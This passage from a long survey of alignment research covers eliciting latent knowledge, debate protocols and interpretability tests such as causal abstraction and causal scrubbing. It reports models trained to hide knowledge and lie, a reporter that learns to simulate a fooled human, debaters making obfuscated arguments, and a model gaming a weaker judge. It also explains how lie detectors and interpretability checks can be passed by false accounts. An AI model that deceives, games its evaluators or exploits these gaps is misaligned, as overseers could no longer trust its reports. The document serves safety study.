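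- (a) Reading the rows as X(0), X(1) and so on gives the constraints. If you then maximise the log determinant, you get a matrix that makes good predictions.
- (b) Under the same reading, matrices with higher log determinants describe the real world.

Explanation (b) uses one claim to explain both why f's constraints agree with what we know about the world and why the maximising leads to good forecasts. This may make (b) simpler than (a), and so more probable from the start. On a common convention, each extra bit needed to state a claim halves its starting probability, so if (b) took 30 fewer bits to state, it would start out about a billion times as probable as (a). If A accepts (b), it should believe the whole matrix and not just the corner.

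Christiano hopes that (b) does better exactly when we would agree, on reflection, that the matrix captures reality. He has no proof, and says he doesn't have a formal account of Bayesian reasoning that can be applied here. As with the atoms, he also has to hope that searching through possible readings of the rows takes little more work than finding f did.

### A reasoner that designs another reasoner

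We sometimes trust a program that has no track record. If a program searches for mathematical proofs and keeps only those that pass a proof checker, we trust its theorems because of how it works. A trained agent could similarly reason its way to a new strategy and adopt it with little or no testing. A then can't use past successes to decide whether to believe what the strategy implies.

Suppose f designs a new reasoner, g. We trust g because we trust f and f trusts g. If A dominates f, and f is justified in thinking that g will work, then A will think so too and understand why. Matching g is then the same problem as matching f, except that A now starts with everything f knows. Christiano expects the approach that worked for f to work for g too, unless it depended on details of what the onlooker knew at the start.

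He is tentatively optimistic about this case. But the argument assumes A already matches f. If f works like the matrix predictor and A can't interpret it, A won't know why f relies on g either.

In all four cases, C includes the process that produced the final reasoning. Christiano asked for this in *Nuances with ascription universality*, in his reply about the deceptive system's lookup table. An overseer could easily match a table of the stock-market forecasts, for example, but only the process that filled in the table would contain a matrix.

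### The vault and the two reporters

We could try to train a network to apply a bridging hypothesis instead of asking the overseer to find one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out this version of the problem. In its scenario, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

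Some of these actions are far too complicated for people to follow. Such actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look perfect. The predictor must in some sense represent the swap, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted the video so well. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how it works.

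ARC's starting proposal is to attach a *reporter* to the predictor, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions in English. People train the reporter on simple situations, in which they are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two things that it could learn:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, and reports where it is.
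- A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

As with the system that learned from an engineer's verdicts on code, training can't separate the two reporters, because people can only label situations they understand. The reporters give different answers about the fake diamond. The simulator reports that it is safe, because a person watching the video would think so.

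Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator doesn't. Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about this, separate from their result about evaluators who make no mistakes in training. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, then every agent that scores as well as possible under every shift in its environment gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.

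Adding training examples in which people try to fool each other helps only partly. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. A reporter that simulates the people being fooled will get some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough person, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would score as well as the translator on this data. It would still fail if the AI system used a trick based on physics that no human knows.

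Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider penalising the reporter for how it works. One such penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor computes the video last, and the simulator needs the video, whereas the translator can read off the diamond's location earlier. So training could penalise a reporter for all the computation behind every value it reads, plus the computation it does itself. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips an hour later. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor works out whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person would believe from the video.

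In the counterexample, a more careful robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the time of the tampering, it is already clear that people won't believe there was a theft, but not yet whether there will be one. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favours it, and the shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy there because people's beliefs about the training situations are correct.

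ARC drops a proposal once somebody describes a plausible case where it fails, even an unlikely one. The careful robber example shows that the penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would work in practice. A later proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, checks whether the diamond appears safe for the usual reason and doesn't need a reporter.

### Experiments on language models

Nobody can grade a reporter's answers about a vault that fools everyone, so experimenters use facts they can check and a model that knows them but doesn't report them. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word that appeared nowhere in its training data or its prompt. They could recover the word both with and without looking inside the model. A larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge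 from Language Models* (2025), followed with models that used a fact, such as the user's gender, but denied knowing it. Information from the models' internals consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but the best methods used only input and output text.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden knowledge in models that were not built for such research. Chinese developers train some of their models to censor politically sensitive topics, and these models often give false answers about events that they occasionally describe correctly. Several methods made true answers more common, including training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, but none removed all the falsehoods. The models were nearly as good as an uncensored model at recognising their own false answers.

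These results are encouraging for knowledge that a model holds in ordinary human terms. They don't test whether anyone could find a bridging hypothesis, because a model that can state the fact in English already has one.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that does without human labels. It searches for labels that are consistent with each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. The idea is that such labels will all reflect a single concept that the model has. The method matched or beat human supervision in realistic settings, and did much better than human labels at identifying an author's gender from a writing sample, a task at which models are far better than people.

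That concept may not be truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a less compute-intensive variant of this method and several others, including some that learn from easy examples and are then tested on hard ones. The task was to pick the correct solution to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of political statements, nearly every method sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked for factual correctness. Without labels, someone using such a method might not notice these failures.

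An effect of a character's beliefs is a small version of the human simulator's error. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to look for something similar inside models. Probes that learned to tell true from false in one area, such as logic or ethics, worked well in others, such as facts about fiction. They did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to agree with a user, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the areas together did well on all of them, so the activations contain the information, but training that probe required examples in which the experimenters already knew that the model was giving in to the user.

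Lie detectors have a related weakness. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four of them on 31 models instructed to lie, and the detectors worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to lie without instructions. One of these, asked to translate a sentence into French, used feminine endings for the user, then denied knowing the user's gender. For the three detectors that don't read a model's written reasoning, median accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers kept only examples where the hidden belief showed up in the reasoning.

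Cooney and colleagues had to check what the model believed, because a model that gives a false answer isn't lying if it believes the answer or has only learned a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that standard fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not what it believes. But showing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues accept that this limits such tests to lies that somebody can already detect in at least one setting.

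One training method uses a model's ability to simulate its evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the model during training how flawed its evaluator is, and afterwards telling it that the evaluator is ideal. In the paper's test, a model judged users' answers to single-digit additions and got some reward for agreeing with wrong ones, depending on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was. When the prompt described the evaluator as not suggestible at all, which never happened in training, the model approved about 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% after ordinary training. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. The experimenters also knew the evaluator's exact flaw and could state it as a number, whereas in the vault, people would have to describe an evaluator who sees through tricks that they don't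 understand themselves.

The closest thing to ARC's reporter is a language model that reads another model's activations and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that such readers could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a model, although they had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that more specialised training, on the activations of a model with a secret, can make a reader fail to detect the concept it should reveal.

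Testing these readers raises the vault problem again, because somebody has to decide which of their descriptions are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies a system that turns activations into text and then tries to rebuild the activations from the text. The study avoids the problem by labelling only what the conversation up to that point settles, and acknowledges that this limits what it can test. Such a test would usually exclude questions like whether the camera shows the real room.

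## What a person can check with the help of AI assistants

*Ascription universality* requires that, for every computation, some version of the assisted overseer is at least as well informed as the computation. *Towards formalizing universality* lists designs that might achieve this. Three are idealised, meaning that the AI systems always find the best option when they search for something.

- **Debate:** perfect debaters argue before a human judge.
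- **HCH with an optimiser:** the people in the tree of consultants can also call on perfect optimisation, within a budget that depends on the computation's complexity.
- **HCH with advice:** one tree, called Info, scores pieces of text as advice on a question. An optimiser finds the text with the highest score, and a second tree, called Answer, uses it to answer the question. The advice can be about as long as a description of the computation.

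For the stock-market matrix, the best advice might be the right reading of its rows, which people could perhaps check but not find.

Nobody has a perfect optimiser, so practical versions use ordinary training and make up for its limits by giving the overseer access to the computation. Debaters that share a model's weights and activations could also train alongside it and cite individual examples from its training data. The people in an HCH tree could use interpretability tools to help work out what a model's internal numbers mean.

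Christiano asks separately whether the procedure would be universal if every search were perfect, and whether shared weights or interpretability tools are good enough to replace perfect search. He doesn't expect a practical version to be universal unless its idealised version is, and he thinks all the practical versions need further ideas. He also doubts that the idealised versions are universal unless people receive only inputs they can handle sensibly. Those inputs must still be varied enough for universality.

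Most formal work concerns the first question, and replaces universality with something easier to define: which yes-or-no questions a limited judge can get right.

### What perfect debaters could show a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is a common stand-in for "practical". Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system can offer evidence for the judge to check, the judge can answer the questions in NP. With two debaters who take a fixed number of turns, each extra turn lets the judge reach one more level of the polynomial hierarchy.

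If the number of turns in a debate can grow polynomially with the question's length, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The judge can manage this because the debaters choose which part of the argument to examine. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 12 primes from 0 to 31, when there are 11. The rules make her split her count between the two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half whose count he disputes. They then repeat the process on that half.

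| Disputed range | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 6 in 0–15, 6 in 16–31 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 3 in 16–23, 3 in 24–31 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 1 in 24–27, 2 in 28–31 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 in 24–25, 1 in 26–27 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 for 26, 1 for 27 | 27 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of numbers adds up and that 27 is 3 × 9. If Alice lies, her number for at least one half must be false at every split, so she does best to give the true answer, 11, at the start. A range of about a million numbers would take 20 rounds. The same method works for any deterministic computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, Bob disputes one half, and they continue until a single step is left.

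The judge can decide a debate after reading only part of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many parts the judge must look at. For every problem in PSPACE/poly, a class slightly larger than PSPACE that allows a fixed hint for each input length, this number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of the count is wrong. This is easy for numbers up to 31 but infeasible for numbers hundreds of digits long. Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only" and don't expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

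### Debaters with limited time

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. In a debate about a computation of T steps, some of which require a human judgement, an honest debater can win with about T log T steps of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed to settle the debate stays constant as T grows.

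In the protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters can also *cross-examine* each other by questioning separate copies of their opponent that can't communicate, so a lying debater has to stay consistent without knowing what the other copies answered. If Alice drafts a contract of 10,000 clauses, a person might read only the one Bob disputes and a few others it depends on.

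People don't always agree. Suppose Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study has the flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks several people and compares the result with her figure.

The number of human judgements needed then depends on how much small errors in these probabilities matter. If changing each probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most about Kε, the protocol needs on the order of K² human judgements. This number is constant if K is, but once K gets close to the square root of T, the protocol no longer meaningfully reduces the human's work.

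The main limitation is that Alice has to write out a complete argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a human-checkable version of a computation can be far too long to produce, even when a version an AI system could check is short. Letting the debaters open one branch at a time, as in the prime-counting example, would help.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

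*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports a serious flaw in opening one branch at a time. In debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often make an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

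For example, nobody knows the factors of the huge number RSA-2048, but a quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime by arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false statement F. A debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. An opponent who examines one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

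The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. If the judge did, a dishonest opponent could attack an honest argument by saying there must be an error somewhere. In the RSA case, the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is so hard that failing to find an error proves little. Barnes and Christiano found nothing similar to point to in the physics arguments.

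They conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can be trusted only for a class of questions called MA, which is much smaller than PSPACE. Roughly, these are questions for which the debater could write out a complete argument that the judge could check, possibly with random spot checks. Amplification has a similar problem, since someone can split a question into smaller ones that the assistants don't know how to answer.

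An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something from long experience without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This matters a lot for universality. Barnes and Christiano say that debate is for verifying step-by-step reasoning, and that knowledge a model gained by finding patterns in data may need other methods. Debate therefore looks more promising for Christiano's example of the poker rules than for his example of the stock-market matrix.

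Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that AI systems' advantage over people will probably come less from raw computation than from facts they have learned and people haven't. They also criticise earlier theory for assuming that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. For any fixed number d above 1, there are problems where the best deterministic debaters make at most d mistakes if the judge is reliable, but k corrupted verdicts lead to at least on the order of d × k mistakes.

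### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate* is designed so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes a claim, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for it. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones. She has to do this before she sees his next estimates.
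2. Bob gives probabilities for how the smaller claims will turn out. Together, these imply a new probability for the current claim.
3. Alice gains in proportion to the gap between Bob's old and new probabilities if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong.
4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

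Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can state that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't exploit this, because she would have to know where his probabilities are wrong. Under the older protocol, Bob would have lost because he couldn't locate the flaw.

The theorem states that for every strategy Alice could use, there is a Bob who keeps her from gaining much by giving wrong answers, on average over the questions, and who needs a limited multiple of her computing power. This multiple includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of claims in each split. With ten claims that factor is already about a billion, so each split can contain only a few claims. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him, because the proof's procedure for constructing him requires the true answers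 at each step and can't be run in practice.

An honest Alice has a different problem. Bob can attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on each of many claims, and if the conclusion needs all of them, the small doubts add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be *ρ-stable*. If each answer to a smaller claim has a chance of at most ε of being changed, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε.

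This must hold for every ε, and however the changes are correlated.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 do, changing the majority would require overturning about a quarter of them, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, overturning any one of them is enough, and ρ is 50. An argument that needs all of its q steps has a ρ of q. For example, Alice might argue part by part that none of the q parts of a computer design contains a back door. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that she supply many tests, so that her case doesn't depend on any single one.

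The original 2025 theorem defined stability incorrectly. A July 2026 version corrects the definition, which now limits changes in each claim's overall probability instead of using probabilities conditional on other claims.

Only the guarantee for an honest Alice depends on stability. She loses if the only correct argument she can find is unstable, but a dishonest Alice still can't expect to win with an unstable one. An overseer would then wrongly reject some good actions, which is a drawback but safer than approving bad ones.

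*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's split is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the split. In the example where Alice counts two thirds of the studies as supporting the drug, if the majority actually don't, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supportive, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of these.

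Over d rounds his chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d, so the debaters must repeat the debate about ρ^d times. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is about a thousand debates, whereas checking every branch of a tree with 99 claims per split would mean checking about 9.5 billion claims. The guarantee holds for each question, and following the protocol honestly is the best strategy for either debater, whatever the other does.

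Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only human judgements and no information about how people reach them. Checking long, delicate arguments with less effort therefore requires further assumptions about those judgements.

### Experiments with people and weaker models as judges

Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they already wanted to. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and about half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

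With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an encouraging gain, though still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI consultant argued for one of the statements, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. When several people judged together and their votes were weighted, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate on code, logic and maths problems beats consultancy only if the judge is already capable enough.

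Training debaters to win tests the judge harder. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary training, the judge's scores rose but the share of correct answers eventually fell, because the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic, played by the same model, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

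This worked only with a limit on the critic's length. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, since the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem, but they also stop a critic from explaining anything complicated.

There is also some doubt about whether judges benefit from seeing one side expose the other's errors, which the theory of debate depends on. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters made judges 4 percentage points more accurate, but judges did nearly as well when they read two opposing arguments whose writers hadn't seen each other's work. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails*, the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, reports misaligned incentives even though the rewards were carefully matched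 to the theory.

None of these experiments appears to have given a debater access to the weights or activations of the model it was arguing about. Kenton and colleagues' critic has the same weights as the model it criticises, but it is given only the visible solution, not the hidden reasoning. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave debaters a passage of text that the judge lacked. The experiments therefore give little evidence on Christiano's second question, whether access to a model's internals can replace perfect search.

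*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a form of debate in which one debater, Alice, could inspect the internals of the other, Bob, and win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or dangerous thinking. She might say that a certain pattern of activations means Bob knows about a back door. Bob could deny this, and the judge would need some way to decide who is right.

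## Matching a model to a simpler causal account

When Alice claims that a pattern of activations in Bob's network represents a back door, and Bob denies it, the judge can settle part of the dispute by experiment. Developers can overwrite any activation while a network runs and see how the output changes. If the pattern represents a back door, writing it into the network while Bob examines a harmless design should make him treat the design as if it had one.

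*Causal abstraction* gives a formal criterion for judging a simple account of a network's computation. The account describes the network's steps from input to output and specifies which activations correspond to each step. It is correct if it predicts what the network will do when someone changes those activations.

### Swapping one state for another

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. A person might add x and y first and then z, so the proposed account has two intermediate variables, S = x + y and w = z, and its output is S + w. It places S at one location in the network, L1, and w at another, L2. Correct sums are no evidence for this account, because a network that added y and z first would also produce them.

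To test it, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L1. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite L1 with the recorded activations and let the network compute everything after L1 as usual. This is an *interchange intervention*. According to the account, S is now 4 + 5 = 9 and z is still 3, so the output should be 12. The output would still be 6 if L1 did not contribute to the sum, and 9 if L1 held only x.

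This swap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that stored y + z at L1 would also output 12 (1 + 5 + 6), as would one that stored x + z. Replacing (4, 5, 6) with (4, 5, 7) distinguishes the account from these alternatives, since the account still predicts 12 but the other two networks would output 13. Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, here a million ordered pairs, and require the same for w and L2.

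The general definition compares the network, a causal model whose variables are its activations, with the account, a causal model with far fewer variables. An *intervention* on either model sets some variables to chosen values and lets everything that depends on them change. A map, τ, translates states of the network into values of the account's variables. In the basic version, each of the account's variables has its own group of neurons, the groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group. Every value one of the account's variables can take must correspond to some state of the network.

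Let N(x, i) be the state of the network on input x under intervention i. Let i\* be the translation of i into the account's variables, and A(x, i\*) the state of the account. The account is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(N(x, i)) = A(x, i\*)

for every input and every permitted intervention. On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then apply it to the account. Both routes must lead to the same place. In practice, researchers usually permit only activations that the network produces on some input, as in the swap above.

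*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) is a later, more general treatment. It allows interventions that change how a variable depends on others, as well as ones that fix its value. It fits many existing ways of studying networks into this framework, including the second test described below, and formally defines partial faithfulness.

Few real networks match a simpler causal account perfectly, so partial faithfulness matters. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the output that the account predicts.

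### A test on a language model

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on BERT, an early language model. They trained it to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The right answers came from an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step. BERT got 88.50% of a hard test set right, while a simpler network, an LSTM, got 46.32%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did well because it had learned something like the algorithm.

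The researchers took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had labelled correctly and tested one step of the algorithm at a time. One step works out how the objects of the two sentences are related, for instance whether one phrase is more specific than the other. For each location where BERT might store this relation, they swapped activations between examples, which gave a million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap led to the answer the algorithm predicted. For almost every step, this group was a sizeable share of the 1,000 examples in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM.

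The match was partial in two ways. The researchers found each group by looking at the results, so an overseer wouldn't know in advance whether the account applies to the next sentence. They also tested the steps separately, which doesn't show that BERT carries out the whole algorithm at once. The test was still far more selective than probing, which can pick up information that the network never uses. At nearly every location examined, probes found information about how the objects were related, but swaps showed that only a few of these locations affected the answer in the right way.

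A network can store several quantities across the same neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations that puts each variable of the account on its own set of coordinates. The method found perfect matches for two relations, whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. But an account can match perfectly and still misdescribe what the network has computed. The representation it found for entailment could be broken down into parts that represented the individual words. Replacing both words with those from another input also replaces the relation between them, so the account's predictions would be correct even if the network had stored only the words at that point.

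Researchers have since applied the method to larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) reports that Alpaca, a model with billions of parameters, solves a simple numerical problem in a way that people can follow. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses distributed alignment search to study how Llama reasons about cyclical concepts, and concludes that the model relies on ordinary base-10 addition.

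In all these studies, someone had to propose the account before testing it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong accounts may miss the model's actual structure. Swaps could likewise help an overseer check an interpretation of the stock-market matrix, but not find one.

### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

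*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a different test. Any account of a network implies that many details don't matter. Causal scrubbing replaces all of those details at once with values from other inputs and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the account, activation A represents whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, D combines them, and the third number and activation C are irrelevant. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the procedure can replace A's value with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. B can take its value from any input whose second number is above 3, and C from any input at all. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, choosing at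 random among the permitted replacements at each step, so one run can mix activations from many inputs.

Redwood Research argues that setting the irrelevant activations to zero instead would test the wrong claim. The network may depend on C having roughly its usual size, even if C carries no useful information about the present input. A zero can put the network into a state it never normally enters, so performance may drop for reasons unrelated to the account.

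The result is a single score. Write L for the network's average *loss*, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. Then

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original),

where L_random is the loss after shuffling the right answers. An account that recovers 100% has left out nothing that affects the average.

Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. The string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, but isn't balanced because a bracket closes too early. In the proposed account, two of the network's components check the count and the first bracket, and a third checks that nothing closes too early. Two versions that described how only some of these components get their information recovered 88% and 84%. The full version, which mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in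 a single run, recovered 72%. The account was roughly right but missed something that affected performance.

The second experiment concerned *induction*, a behavior of language models. If "Maria Lopez" appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts "Lopez" after the next "Maria". In a model with two layers, a simple account of this behavior recovered only 35% of performance. When the researchers allowed information to flow along several more paths, the figure rose to 86%.

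Part of such a rise in the score can be automatic, because each path added to an account rules out some replacements. An account in which every detail mattered would allow no replacements, so it would score 100% without explaining anything. The score therefore means little unless we also know how much the account simplifies the model.

One of the method's authors later commented under the post that its main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months afterwards. This author thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they do on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that people had used causal scrubbing on toy models with decent success, and that an earlier explanation of how a small network does modular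 arithmetic had held up quite well.

### False accounts that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2023, tested the method on small artificial computations whose workings were known. In one, a program added four digits in a certain order, and the researchers tested 24 accounts that differed only in the order of addition. Accounts equivalent to the true one had an error of 0, and the error of the others increased with the number of intermediate sums they got wrong. For comparison, shuffling the right answers gave an error of 68.2.

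Other false accounts passed scrubbing. Suppose the task is XOR, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and the network outputs the first bit. The false account is that the network outputs the second bit. To test this account, scrubbing keeps the second bit and picks the first at random.

| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Account's output | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
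|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The network gets worse on two inputs and better on the other two, so its average error stays at 0.5 and the account appears perfect. An interchange test would reject the account, because it gives the wrong output for 01 and 10 even before any swap. Causal scrubbing only checks whether the network still performs as well on average, without comparing the network's output with the account's.

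This network did no better than guessing, but the same thing can happen with a model that does better. In a second example, a program adds up a list of numbers, and its result is always 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the false account is that this number doesn't matter. When scrubbing replaces it at random, the error falls to 0 a quarter of the time, rises to 4 a quarter of the time and otherwise stays at 2. The average error is again unchanged, whereas shuffling the answers raises it to 6. Checking the error on each input separately would have shown that both accounts were false.

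Scrubbing can also catch mistakes that a limited interchange test misses. Suppose the network that adds three numbers does store x + y at L1, but keeps z at a third location, L3, and doesn't use L2. Someone who swaps only L1 will find every prediction correct. Scrubbing would fill L3 with activations from a random input, because the account doesn't mention L3, and the sums would be wrong. Geiger and colleagues' full requirement would also catch this error, since swapping L2 would have no effect. But researchers who test one variable at a time, as in the BERT study, might miss it.

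Neither test alone can distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every design with a back door in the test set also came from one supplier, an activation that represents the supplier would pass as one that represents the back door. Both tests can also accept an account that is too coarse. "This part sorts a list" is true of many sorting procedures, some of which might do something else on a list outside the test set. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* concludes that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

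Redwood Research expected some failures of this kind. A model might follow a rule of thumb and have other components that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule works, those components only hurt performance, so an account that leaves them out can score too well. Redwood proposed letting an opponent make the account more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If the original account left out something important, the opponent can add it and show how the score changes. As in debate, this works only if the opponent can find the omission.

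### A map that does all the work

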